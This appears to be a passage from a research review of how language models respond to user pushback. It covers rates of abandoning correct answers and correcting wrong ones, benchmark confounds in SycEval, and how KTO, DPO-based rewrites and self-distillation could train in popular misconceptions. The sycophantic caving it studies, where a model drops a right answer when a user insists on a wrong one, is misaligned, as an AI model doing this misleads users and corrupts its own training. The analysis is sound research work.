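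Some models are more selective about accepting an answer the user names. Phi-4, a larger model in Tran's study, started with about 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones. It gave up 8 of the right ones when the user objected and named a wrong answer. When the user instead named the right answer, it corrected 50 errors and changed none of its right answers. A model can therefore be open to valid corrections and fairly resistant to mistaken ones even when both take the same form, presumably because it can often recognise the right answer when the user names it.

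Gupta and colleagues found the same asymmetry on multiple-choice questions. They compared a challenge that named no answer with one that named an option, which was correct if the model's original answer had been wrong and incorrect otherwise.

| Model | *k*, no answer named | *k*, wrong answer named | *c*, no answer named | *c*, right answer named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18.5% | 43.5% | 12.1% | 77.8% |
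| Qwen3-4B | 2.0% | 1.0% | 13.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3% | 59.2% | 44.2% | 96.0% |

All three models accepted correct suggestions much more often than wrong ones, and Qwen3-4B hardly ever accepted a wrong one. Gupta and colleagues did not test cases where the user rejects a wrong answer and proposes another wrong one, though this must be common on hard questions. Tran tested such cases, and Qwen2.5-7B corrected none of its 81 errors.

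Users may also paste in evidence, which helps mainly when it contains the right answer. Tran collected errors that remained after the question was repeated, then showed the model one sentence retrieved from a relevant document. Across four models, 90 of 111 errors disappeared when the sentence contained the right answer, but only 20 of 330 did when it didn't. Sentences without the answer also cut accuracy on previously correct answers from 100% to 78% in the best case and 30% in the worst. A user who quotes a relevant-looking passage that doesn't settle the question may therefore lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

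Islam and colleagues found that models generally gave up right answers most often when the user simply stated a wrong answer, and less often when the user expressed confidence or cited credentials. GPT-5.4-Mini gave up 68% of its right answers after a bare statement and 24% when the user expressed conviction. The bare statement was still the most effective when the researchers reworded the messages for a smaller set of questions.

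The model's uncertainty also explains some of the caving. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) recorded the probability that small open models assigned to their first answers. When comparing a right answer that Qwen3-4B later abandoned with one it kept, the abandoned answer had the lower initial probability about 80% of the time. But Qwen3-4B also abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had assigned at least 90% probability. Doubt about the answer, at least as measured by the model's probabilities, does not easily explain those reversals.

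### How the test's wording affects the score

If a benchmark names an answer in only some conditions, the large effect of naming one can be mistaken for the effect of something else. Gupta and colleagues found this problem in SycEval, a 2025 benchmark that compares objections made before the model answers with objections made afterwards. On mathematics questions, SycEval reported sycophancy rates of 61.75% for the early objections and 56.52% for the late ones, and attributed the difference to timing.

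An objection made before the model answers has to name the answer it favours, so SycEval's early objections always did. Its late objections, made after the answer, named one only at the two strongest of four levels, which added a made-up justification or citation. Gupta and colleagues wrote late objections that name an answer at every level. They tested these on multiple-choice questions and in SycEval's own free-form procedure, covering five combinations of model and format.

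With timing held constant, naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's suggestion by 14 to 49 points. With naming held constant, the timing effect reversed in three of the five cases, with models giving in less to early objections than to late ones. The effect kept its original direction in one of the other cases and was too small to distinguish from zero in the last. The cause is especially clear in the free-form results for Llama-3.1-8B. Naming an answer added almost 50 points at the two weaker levels, where SycEval's late objection had not named one, but only about 5 at the stronger levels, where it had.

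This means that SycEval's published comparison can't isolate the effect of timing for any model. This doesn't show how much of the published five-point gap came from naming, though, because SycEval tested commercial models and Gupta and colleagues tested small open ones.

Instructions that exist only to make replies easy to grade, such as "Reply with only the single letter of your answer," are another confound. On 36 questions that both models had answered correctly, Gupta and colleagues moved such an instruction from the objection to the original question. The cave rate rose by 19 points for Qwen2.5-3B and fell by 8 for Qwen3-4B. The sample is small and the instruction's wording changed slightly, so the exact sizes deserve little weight. In the free-form test, the researchers moved SycEval's own instruction word for word. Llama-3.1-8B's cave rate fell from 54.7% to 42.8%, while Qwen3-4B's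 overall tendency to follow the user stayed the same. A benchmark with one fixed template could therefore rank two models by how they react to a formatting instruction.

How a benchmark combines its results also affects how sycophantic a model appears. SycEval calls a change from a wrong answer to a right one "progressive sycophancy", and a pooled score counts these corrections together with cases where the model abandons a right answer. When the user named an answer, Llama-3.1-8B's pooled rate of following the user rose from 28% to 77%, but part of that rise came from its correction rate, which went from 44% to 96%. Pooled scores also depend on how many questions the model got wrong at the start, since only those can be corrected.

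A test that records only a model's most likely reply can miss caving altogether. If a model caves in 20% of its possible replies to a question, its most likely reply will probably keep the original answer, and the test will detect no caving. Gupta and colleagues drew 20 replies per question for this reason. Lee and Tran each recorded one, generated by always taking the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so they may have missed some of the less frequent changes in both directions.

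### Whether a bare challenge can repair an error

Lee's experiment suggests that limiting models to short replies hides much of their ability to correct wrong answers when challenged. The models had to immediately pick a letter in answer to four-option questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Lee then wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", let the model reply up to a fixed length, and recorded its final choice.

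When Qwen3-4B was challenged on its MMLU answers and had at most 96 tokens for its reply, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones, which slightly lowered its accuracy. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. Its full replies were typically about 400 tokens long, so the 96-token limit usually cut it off before it had worked through the problem.

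This seems to contradict Tran, who found that bare challenges lead models to abandon right answers but to correct few wrong ones. However, the two studies measured similar correction rates for short replies: 15% in Tran's test of the bare challenge (12 of 81 errors) and 12.3% in Lee's. They disagree about what happens when the model can reason before answering, and Tran's questions called for brief answers with no prompt to reason. Tran acknowledges that the experiments on persistent errors don't rule out correction through step-by-step reconsideration. The message asking the model to answer again also told it not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong, which probably discouraged corrections.

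Reply length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Lee's models could see the right answer among four options. A model that drops a wrong option and picks one of the other three at random will be right a third of the time, while a model that drops a wrong answer to a trivia question has almost no chance of guessing the right one. But guessing can't account for all of the corrections with long replies. Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers, and it would have corrected only about 33% if it had changed every one of them at random.

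The subject matter differs as well. Working through a calculation or eliminating options helps with many exam questions, but if a model doesn't know who painted a picture, another 900 tokens may not help. Tran ran one test on school mathematics, also with short answers, and found that asking again corrected 14 of 188 errors. This suggests that models don't correct errors on reasoning problems without space to reason, but the test isn't conclusive because it repeated the question instead of challenging the answer.

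The cave rates differ more than the correction rates. They were 60% for Tran's bare challenge and 8% to 14% for Qwen3-4B on MMLU. The studies used different models and counted caving differently. Lee always made the model finish by choosing a letter, while Tran's model wrote a free-form answer and could lose credit by backing away from the right answer without settling on another.

Lee's design also leaves open how much of the correction is due to the challenge itself. The model gave its first answer without any reasoning and could reason only after the user objected. It might have found many of the same errors if it had received 1,024 tokens for the original question, or a neutral "Please explain your answer", but Lee didn't test this. Jie Huang and colleagues (2023) found that models often fail to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and Lee suggests that a bare challenge can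 serve as such feedback. That may be so, but the data are equally compatible with the explanation that reasoning helps. The difference matters for current assistants that reason before their first answer, because they have already made the corrections that come from reasoning alone.

Reasoning before answering also doesn't reliably prevent caving. Islam and colleagues tested five models that reason before they answer, and four of them still gave up between a quarter and a half of their correct answers. In many cases, the model had reworked its reasoning to fit the user's claim, which led it to the wrong answer. When the researchers restored the model's reasoning from before the pressure and let it answer again, 79.2% of the caved answers on mathematics problems became correct again. Reasoning gives a model a chance to check the user's objection, but the model can also use it to justify agreeing.

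OLMo-2-7B, another model in Lee's study, behaved very differently depending on whether it could write a reply. When it had to choose a final letter without replying, it never changed an answer. When it replied in full on MMLU, it abandoned 19.7% of its right answers and corrected 33.7% of its wrong ones, and it opened about 80% of its replies with a concession to the user.

### When a challenge improves accuracy

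Whether challenges help overall depends on the balance between caving and repair, and on how many answers there are of each kind to lose or fix. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before the challenge. Afterwards the model still has the right answers it kept, *a*(1 − *k*), and has gained the errors it repaired, (1 − *a*)*c*. The change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

A challenge therefore raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *ak*, which rearranges to

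*a* < *c* / (*c* + *k*).

On MMLU with long replies, Qwen3-4B starts with an accuracy (*a*) of 66%. When challenged, it corrects 43.2% of its wrong answers (*c*) and loses 13.6% of its right ones (*k*). Out of 1,000 answers, it corrects about 147 of the 340 wrong ones and loses about 90 of the 660 right ones, for a net gain of 57 answers, or 5.7 points. The break-even accuracy is *c* / (*c* + *k*), or 76%, so a model with the same two rates that started above 76% would lose accuracy when challenged.

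The table applies the rule to several of Lee's tests and, in the last row, to Tran's bare challenge.

| Model and questions | Reply limit | *a* | *k* | *c* | Break-even | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | 59% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | 76% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | 63% | −2.6 |
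| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | 77% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | 93% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | 74% | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trivia | Short answer | 59.5% | 59.7% | 14.8% | 20% | −29.5 |

The losses of 1.2 and 1.3 points are within the margin of error. The rule must hold for these data because it follows from the definitions of the three quantities. It is less dependable for predicting results on new questions, because *k* and *c* change with the questions. Between MMLU and the easier ARC questions, Qwen3-4B's cave rate fell from 13.6% to 3.6% and its break-even accuracy rose from 76% to 93%. Applying the MMLU threshold to ARC would have predicted a loss, but Lee measured a gain.

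All of these tests challenge every answer, whereas real users choose which answers to dispute. In deployment, the *a* in the rule therefore has to be the probability that a *challenged* answer was right, which is one minus P(wrong | pushback). This can change whether a model's response to pushback does more good than harm. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and has Qwen3-4B's long-reply rates on MMLU. If a benchmark challenges all 1,000 of its answers, the model repairs 43 errors and loses 122 right answers. If the challenges come instead from the users in the earlier illustration, who dispute 40 of the wrong answers and 45 of the right ones, it repairs about 17 errors and loses about 6 right answers.

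Reconsidering can lower a model's accuracy when users are worse at spotting errors. At the rates that Huang estimated for users whom the assistant had contradicted, only about 12% of challenged answers would be wrong for a model with 90% accuracy, and the model would lose about 7 points of accuracy on the challenged answers. For these values of *c* and *k*, reconsidering improves accuracy once more than 24% of challenged answers are wrong, so a model can gain from it even when most objections are mistaken.

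Those calculations use *k* and *c* from a test with a single bare challenge, but real users often give more detail when they object. Naming an answer increases caving in some models, but it can increase repair even faster. With the multiple-choice rates from Gupta and colleagues, the rule gives Llama-3.1-8B a break-even accuracy of 60% when the user names no answer and 62% when the user names one. The figure rises from 40% to 64% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 87% to 98% for Qwen3-4B. These figures assume that everyone who objects to a wrong answer can supply the right one. Models would repair fewer answers if users knew only that something was wrong or suggested another wrong answer.

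## What does each training method learn from a mistaken correction?

Suppose a model correctly tells a user that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and the user replies, "No, it's Sydney", a common mistake. If nobody checks the reply before it enters the training data, the damage depends on the training method. Some methods only make "Canberra" less likely, while others also train the model to say "Sydney". One recent method can leave the model almost unchanged if the model can already identify the user's mistake.

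### Making the challenged answer less likely

In polarity training, the developer labels each answer good or bad according to the user's reaction. Training then makes answers labeled good more likely and those labeled bad less likely. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) derived one such method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's psychological research on how people value gains and losses.

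KTO compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before training, π_ref, which is called the reference model. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, it computes

*r* = log [π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)],

which is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. It then gives each labelled answer a value:

- good answer: λ_D σ(β(*r* − *z*₀))
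- bad answer: λ_U σ(β(*z*₀ − *r*)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and *z*₀ is a baseline that reflects how far the model has drifted from the reference model overall. The developer chooses β, which controls how quickly the curve flattens, and the weights λ_D and λ_U. Training maximises the average value. If "Canberra" is labelled bad, training raises its value by lowering *r*, which makes the model less likely to say "Canberra".

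The formula uses only the fact that the user's reply was negative, so it doesn't directly raise the probability of "Sydney". But lowering the probability of "Canberra" raises the total probability of the other answers. Much of that increase will tend to go to the next most likely answer, which is probably the misconception if it's a popular one.

KTO appeals to developers because it needs only one labelled answer per question. The usual alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs a preferred and a rejected answer to the same question. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it still did so after they discarded 90% of the good examples. But their labels came from existing preference data sets, so these results are weak evidence of how well KTO works with pushback from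 chat logs.

KTO has some protection against false labels. The logistic curve is nearly flat at both ends, so an answer whose *r* is far from the baseline has little effect on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this helps with noise, because an answer may be mislabelled if training keeps pushing it in the opposite direction from its label.

This protection does almost nothing for a correct answer that the model already gave with confidence. If the reference model assigns "Canberra" a probability of 0.90, *r* can't exceed log(1/0.90), or about 0.11, because no probability exceeds 1. At the commonly used β of 0.1, and with a baseline near zero, the false label keeps nearly all its weight. To halve that weight, training would have to make the answer more than 40 million times as likely as it was at the start.

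### Why more data need not help

Adding more users doesn't help when many share a misconception, as in the leap-year illustration. Suppose the same invented rates apply here, with 30% of users objecting to "Canberra" and 5% objecting to "Sydney". If an objection scores −1 and no objection scores +1, "Canberra" averages 0.4 and "Sydney" averages 0.9.

More data makes the developer more certain of the wrong ranking. With only ten conversations for each answer, "Canberra" would come out ahead by luck about one time in forty, but with a thousand it practically never would.

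How much this changes the model depends on how closely training holds it to the reference model. The standard RLHF objective trades a high reward against drift from the reference model, and its best solution is

π*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *x*) exp(reward / β),

where a larger β means a stronger penalty for drifting. Suppose the reference model says "Canberra" 90% of the time and "Sydney" 10% of the time. The reward gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds of "Sydney" by exp(0.5/β). At β = 0.5, the trained model still says "Canberra" 77% of the time. At β = 0.1, it says "Sydney" 94% of the time. A developer can protect the right answer by choosing a large β, but the model will then learn less from valid corrections too.

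In KTO, the effect of a mistaken correction also depends on how the labels are weighted. If a share *q* of users object to an answer, the good labels raise its probability with total weight (1 − *q*)λ_D and the bad labels lower it with total weight *q*λ_U, so the answer becomes less likely if *q* is greater than λ_D / (λ_D + λ_U). Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend choosing the weights so that the good examples together count between 1 and 1.5 times as much as the bad ones.

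If users object to 10% of answers and the developer labels the other 90% "good", the recommendation makes each "bad" label count six to nine times as much as a "good" one.

| Weight of a bad label (good = 1) | Objection rate above which an answer loses probability | Net pull on "Canberra" | Net pull on "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.40 | +0.90 |
| 6 | 14% | −1.10 | +0.65 |
| 9 | 10% | −2.00 | +0.50 |

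When every example has the same weight, KTO favours both the right and wrong answers, but favours the wrong one more. The recommended weights make the right answer less likely and the wrong one more likely. If the good and bad examples have equal total weight, KTO suppresses any answer with an above-average objection rate. Correct answers to questions that many people get wrong are especially likely to be suppressed.

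Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that when most people prefer one answer and a minority prefers another, KTO with equal weights moves the model towards the majority's choice. DPO can leave the model more likely to give the minority's answer if the reference model favoured it strongly enough. They consider this an advantage of KTO, which is reasonable for matters of taste. But if most of the people who express a view are wrong about a fact, what Ethayarajh and colleagues regard as DPO's worst case preserves the right answer.

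They acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. They also warn that models influence their users' preferences, which could make those preferences more uniform. The same could happen with beliefs about facts, since someone who hears from an assistant that Sydney is Australia's capital has less reason to object the next time an assistant says it.

### Rewriting the answer to fit the objection

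Polarity training discards the content of the user's reply. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, try to use it. Their approach, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), has a variant called User-Guided Rewrites that works as follows:

1. GPT-4o sorts users' later messages into new requests, further attempts with feedback, further attempts without feedback, and praise.
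2. When a message contains feedback, a language model revises the previous answer to fit it.
3. The revision becomes the preferred answer in a training pair, and the original becomes the rejected one.
4. Filters remove pairs that look unhelpful.
5. DPO trains the model on the remaining pairs.

In about 26.5% of user messages in WildChat, the user tried a request again and gave feedback. GPT-4o sorted the messages using a prompt that contained two of the user's requests but not the answer between them, so at this step it couldn't check whether a complaint about the answer was justified.

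For a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, DPO maximises

log σ(β[log (π(*y*⁺ | *x*, *p*) / π_ref(*y*⁺ | *x*, *p*)) − log (π(*y*⁻ | *x*, *p*) / π_ref(*y*⁻ | *x*, *p*))]),

where *p* is a short summary of the user's preferences, drawn from their past conversations. The formula rewards the model for making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

When a user says "No, it's Sydney", rewriting the answer to agree produces a preference pair that ranks "The capital of Australia is Sydney" above "The capital of Australia is Canberra". This is a more harmful training example than KTO's label, which only marks the Canberra answer as bad, because the pair also trains the model to answer "Sydney".

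Because the method learns only from answers that draw feedback, an accurate model can produce mostly false pairs. Suppose 900 of its answers are "Canberra" and 100 are "Sydney", and users object at the same rates as before, 30% for "Canberra" and 5% for "Sydney". If every objector names the other city and every rewrite adopts it, the log will contain 270 pairs that favour "Sydney" and 5 that favour "Canberra". That is 54 false pairs for each true one, although the model was right 90% of the time.

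The rewriting model could keep "Canberra" despite the user's correction, and the pair would then teach nothing about the capital. But its prompt does little to encourage this. The prompt includes instructions to revise the answer based on the feedback and to follow safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise, but no equivalent instruction about accuracy. It also forbids any mention of the feedback, so the revision can't explain why the user is mistaken. For conversations from WildChat, the rewriting model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In multiple-choice tests by Gupta and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B changed 59% of its right answers when the user named a wrong one.

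The filters are a better safeguard. A reward model scores the original answer and the revision based on the user's preferences, and Jin and colleagues discard any revision that scores lower than the original. They also require the rejected answer to have a length of at least 1,878 and a reward of at least −1, and they remove pairs whose rewards differ by more than 1. They intend these further rules to remove unclear prompts, which tend to produce short answers and large differences in reward.

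The length rule would remove a one-line answer about Canberra, but only because it is short. A long essay on Australian politics could pass, and its revision might change much more than the name of the capital. If the reward model scored the other changes highly enough, the revision would pass despite the false claim. The filter would reliably catch the error only if the reward model could identify the correct capital and gave accuracy enough weight.

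Jin and colleagues' training data has another source of false pairs. They wanted to avoid training on the output of GPT models, so they kept the users' messages from WildChat and had Llama write new answers. As a result, each complaint follows an answer the user never saw. If ChatGPT had said "Sydney" and the user had correctly objected, the same objection could now follow a Llama answer that correctly said "Canberra".

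RLHI nevertheless produced large gains. UserEval, the researchers' own test, uses held-out conversations from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 judges how often a user would prefer the tested model's answer to ChatGPT's original one. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are standard tests of how well a model follows instructions.

| Model | UserEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before training | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
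| Trained on new answers written without the feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Trained on rewrites guided by the feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |

Most of the improvement didn't depend on what users said. Training on fresh answers that the model wrote without seeing the feedback or its earlier attempt gave about 70% of the gain on UserEval and over 95% on the other two tests. Users' feedback helped mainly with personal fit, where one would expect users to contribute most.

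Removing the filters had a much larger effect, reducing RLHI's gain on the user-based evaluation from 23.4 points to 2.5. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the noise in real conversations, which include harmful feedback and feedback that contradicts the user's earlier requests. They didn't report how many mistaken factual corrections the filters removed.

Training with RLHI on simulated conversations about mathematics raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated user pointed to the first faulty step with a comment such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error," but never gave the right answer. This is good evidence that a model can learn from feedback that only locates an error. However, all 10,000 solutions came from a collection in which people had already marked the errors, so every correction was valid. The experiment can't show what happens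 when the user objects to a sound step.

RLHI's other variant, User-Based Rewards, is less exposed to mistaken corrections. It generates 64 answers to a request, scores them with a reward model that takes the user's preferences into account, and trains on the best and worst. The user's objection can affect training only through a summary of how the user likes the assistant to respond, and it never determines what the answer should contain. This variant scored 77.9 on AlpacaEval, compared with 77.0 for the same training with a reward model that ignored individual preferences, so the users' histories contributed very little on that test.

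### Comparing the model's probabilities before and after the objection

Kleine Buening and colleagues use neither a good-or-bad label nor a rewritten answer. They calculate how likely the model finds each token of the original answer, first with only the conversation up to that point and then with the user's next message added. The probabilities in the second case are the *hindsight policy*. For the token *y_i*, the difference gives an advantage:

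*A_i* = log π(*y_i* | *x*, *o*, *y*_before *i*) − log π(*y_i* | *x*, *y*_before *i*).

Here *x* is the conversation before the answer, *o* is the user's next message, and *y*_before *i* is the part of the answer before token *i*. Training makes a token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The technique is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to respond without extra information as it would have responded with that information.

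Suppose the model gives the right answer, "Canberra", a probability of 0.90 before it reads "No, it's Sydney". If the message lowers that probability to 0.30, the advantage is log(0.30/0.90) = −1.10, and training strongly discourages the right answer. If the model treats the correction as mistaken and the probability falls only to 0.88, the advantage is log(0.88/0.90) = −0.02, and training has almost no effect. The user's message is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how much it changes the model's probability.

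This gives self-distillation, unlike a simple count of objections, a way to handle popular misconceptions. Suppose again that 30% of users object to "Canberra" and 5% to "Sydney", and that all other follow-ups have an advantage of zero. Suppose also that when the model says "Sydney" and a user replies "No, it's Canberra", the probability of "Sydney" falls from 0.08 to 0.01, an advantage of −2.08.

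| Model's reaction to "No, it's Sydney" | Average advantage of "Canberra" | Average advantage of "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly persuaded | −0.33 | −0.10 |
| Hardly affected | −0.01 | −0.10 |

Training moves the model towards "Sydney" if the false correction persuades it, and towards "Canberra" if it resists, even though users object to the right answer six times as often as the wrong one. In the first case, the users who accepted "Canberra" without comment don't offset the shift towards "Sydney", because their next messages are about something else and provide almost no training signal.

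The damage can also build up. The hindsight policy comes from the current model, so it changes as training proceeds, and the 0.30 can fall further. Once training has made the model less confident in "Canberra", the next user who insists on "Sydney" may change its answer more easily.

The method therefore relies on the model's own ability to judge corrections. This is an inference from the formula, because Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test the method with false corrections. They did test unrelated messages. When a user asked for an email and then asked what 27 times 4 is, the advantages were close to zero throughout the email. They write on their project page that a model can tell whether a follow-up is relevant and, if it is, how the answer could have been better. But a mistaken correction like "No, it's Sydney" is relevant to the question about the capital even though the answer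 needed no improvement.

The paper's appendices don't contain a test of false corrections either. The closest test is TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Qwen3-8B scored 36.6% before training and 36.5% afterwards, with a standard error of 1.7 points, so training evidently didn't make the model much more prone to these falsehoods in general. But few users in the logs are likely to have raised the benchmark's particular misconceptions, so we can infer little from this result about what the model learns when many users repeat the same misconception.

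The researchers acknowledge in their safety discussion that the method does not by itself distinguish benign from adversarial signals. They suggest including principles for interpreting feedback in the hindsight prompt, but they did not try this.

The existing prompt presents the reply as "a future user message" and tells the model to use it to guide its answer. This favours the user somewhat, because the model isn't told to check whether the message is correct. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the 2026 paper that introduced the technique, went further with a prompt that describes the feedback as coming from an unsuccessful attempt. That wording makes sense when an evaluation has shown that the attempt failed, but in the Canberra conversation it would tell the model that its right answer was wrong.

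It is hard to predict from ordinary tests of caving how much a particular model would resist a mistaken correction in the hindsight prompt. In those tests the user objects after the model has answered, whereas the hindsight prompt places the objection before the answer, so the model has no earlier answer to defend. Two of the four models that Kleine Buening and colleagues trained were Qwen3 models. Gupta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B gave up only 1% of its right answers when a user named a wrong option, which suggests that at least one of the two may be good at resisting false corrections. But that result comes from multiple-choice questions in a normal conversation, not from the hindsight prompt.

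Research on related methods supports the view that the model's judgement is the limiting factor. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) describes agents that learn from hints they write about their own attempts. About a third of the hints were wrong or had no useful content, and the researchers don't claim that the method helps when a model can't diagnose its failure even in retrospect. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about feedback in general, citing a study by Byeon and colleagues in which tutor models gave feedback on other models' work. Tutors that were relatively weak in a subject were more likely to ruin a correct attempt.

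A mistaken correction can pass a check that feedback is on topic. To filter out feedback that has drifted from the question, *Be My Tutor* (2026) has the tutor first name a technical concept from the question, and discards the feedback if that concept doesn't appear in the question's text. "No, it's Sydney" would pass a check like this because it is about the capital of Australia. The paper's method also removes any direct statement of the answer from the feedback, which in the Canberra case would leave the model with a bare "No". That might do less harm than an objection that names a wrong city, though some models give way to bare challenges as well.

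### What self-distillation achieved on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained mainly on WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations in which users expressed dissatisfaction or asked for revisions. They dropped conversations with no follow-up, which left about 14,000. These yielded around 50,000 examples, each containing a conversation, an answer and the user's next message. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the models being trained learned from reactions to other models' answers.

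The table shows scores before and after training. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model judges the tested model's answers to be better than a comparison model's. IFEval tests whether answers follow precise instructions. One ArenaHard column covers mathematics and coding, and the other covers creative writing. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | ArenaHard, maths and coding | ArenaHard, writing | MMLU-Pro |
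|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, random WildChat sample | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

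The clearest gains are in following instructions and pleasing a judge, where users know best what they wanted. The losses are small and mostly in mathematics and coding, where Qwen3-4B lost 1.2 points, and Qwen3-8B lost 0.6 when it trained on a random sample of conversations instead of the selected ones. The researchers think that smaller models interpret the follow-ups less reliably, which would fit the idea that the method depends on the model's judgement. But they give no margins of error, and weaker follow-ups or the older models' answers could also explain such small drops.

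A model might adopt a few popular misconceptions from its users, like the one in the Canberra example, and its average score could still improve on every benchmark in the table, because the benchmarks contain few or no questions about those misconceptions.

The same research shows how quickly self-distillation can change a model when users consistently want the same thing. In one experiment, a simulated user preferred short, casual summaries suitable for beginners. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time. When the user's preference was reversed after 250 interactions, the model's behaviour soon reversed too. This speed is welcome for matters of style, but nobody knows whether a model would learn a false belief as quickly. This experiment couldn't show that, because the judge was instructed not to assess factual correctness.

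Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, even under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the hidden reward of the user in the conversation rather than the accuracy of the answers. A user who is convinced that Australia's capital is Sydney may well find "Sydney" more rewarding than "Canberra".

One of those assumptions, that the hindsight policy is a Bayesian update, also fits objections poorly. In such an update, each answer's probability rises or falls according to how likely the user would be to send this message after it. People say "No, it's Sydney" after hearing "Canberra", and hardly ever after hearing "Sydney", so a literal Bayesian update would make "Canberra" *more* likely. It would also raise the probability of a wrong answer that drew a valid correction. In practice, the prompt leads the model to treat the message as guidance for a better answer, so how the model interprets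 that guidance matters more than the theorem.

### Adding a vote to the model's own judgement

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines polarity training with self-distillation to update an agent while people use it. A judge model scores each action several times as +1, −1 or 0, based on what happened next, such as a user's reply or an error message. The majority score becomes the reward. If the reply contains a meaningful correction, the judge also condenses it into a short hint. The system adds the hint to the agent's prompt and uses the resulting probabilities as a training target, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues do with the user's message itself.

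The two signals complement each other because every scored reply provides a vote, while a hint gives more detail about how to change the answer but is available only for some replies. In Wang and colleagues' example, the agent can learn from "you should have checked the file first" both that it failed and what to do next time.

For the Canberra conversation, the combination can undo the main advantage of self-distillation. The judge might vote −1 because the user is dissatisfied and write the hint "The capital is Sydney". A model that has learned the correct capital could ignore the hint, so the distillation part of the update would be close to zero, but the −1 would still make "Canberra" less likely. Taking several votes doesn't help if the judge reads the user's reaction correctly each time and never checks the fact. Using a stronger model than the agent as the judge would help if it used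 its knowledge to assess the answer and not just the reaction.

When there are several possible hints, the system also picks the one whose target shares the most high-probability tokens with the agent's existing predictions, which keeps training stable. This favours hints that the agent can learn without a drastic change, but not necessarily true ones. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" are both among the agent's most likely tokens before and after the hint, a hint that swaps their order leaves the overlap the same. The system separately limits how much the probability of any one token can count in an update, which reduces the harm from a single false hint but equally reduces the benefit of a true one.

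## Is follow-up feedback too noisy to learn from?

Two research groups have reached opposite conclusions about whether models can learn from follow-up feedback, largely from the same chat logs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that users' spontaneous comments can improve a model. Liu and colleagues found that the comments often added nothing, and that on harder tasks a model trained on answers revised to fit the comments did worse than one trained without them.

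### The 2024 result

In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran their feedback detector over the LMSYS conversations and collected about 174,000 pieces of feedback, roughly 15 negative for every positive one. They then fine-tuned three language models, with 1.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, on about 8,400 of the exchanges that drew positive feedback. For each model, a person compared 100 pairs of answers from the tuned and untuned versions without knowing which version had written which answer. The tuned version won 69% of comparisons for the smallest model, 81.5% for the middle one and 77% for the largest.

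The untuned models were weak opponents because they had been trained to continue text, not to act as assistants, so almost any set of chat examples would have improved them. The researchers checked this by training the largest model, Mistral-7B, on the same number of random LMSYS conversations. With GPT-4 as the judge, that version beat the untuned model 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the version trained on positive feedback. The gap was 4 points with one reward model as the judge and 6 with another. Most of the gain therefore came from training on chats of any kind, and choosing chats that users approved of added a few points at most.

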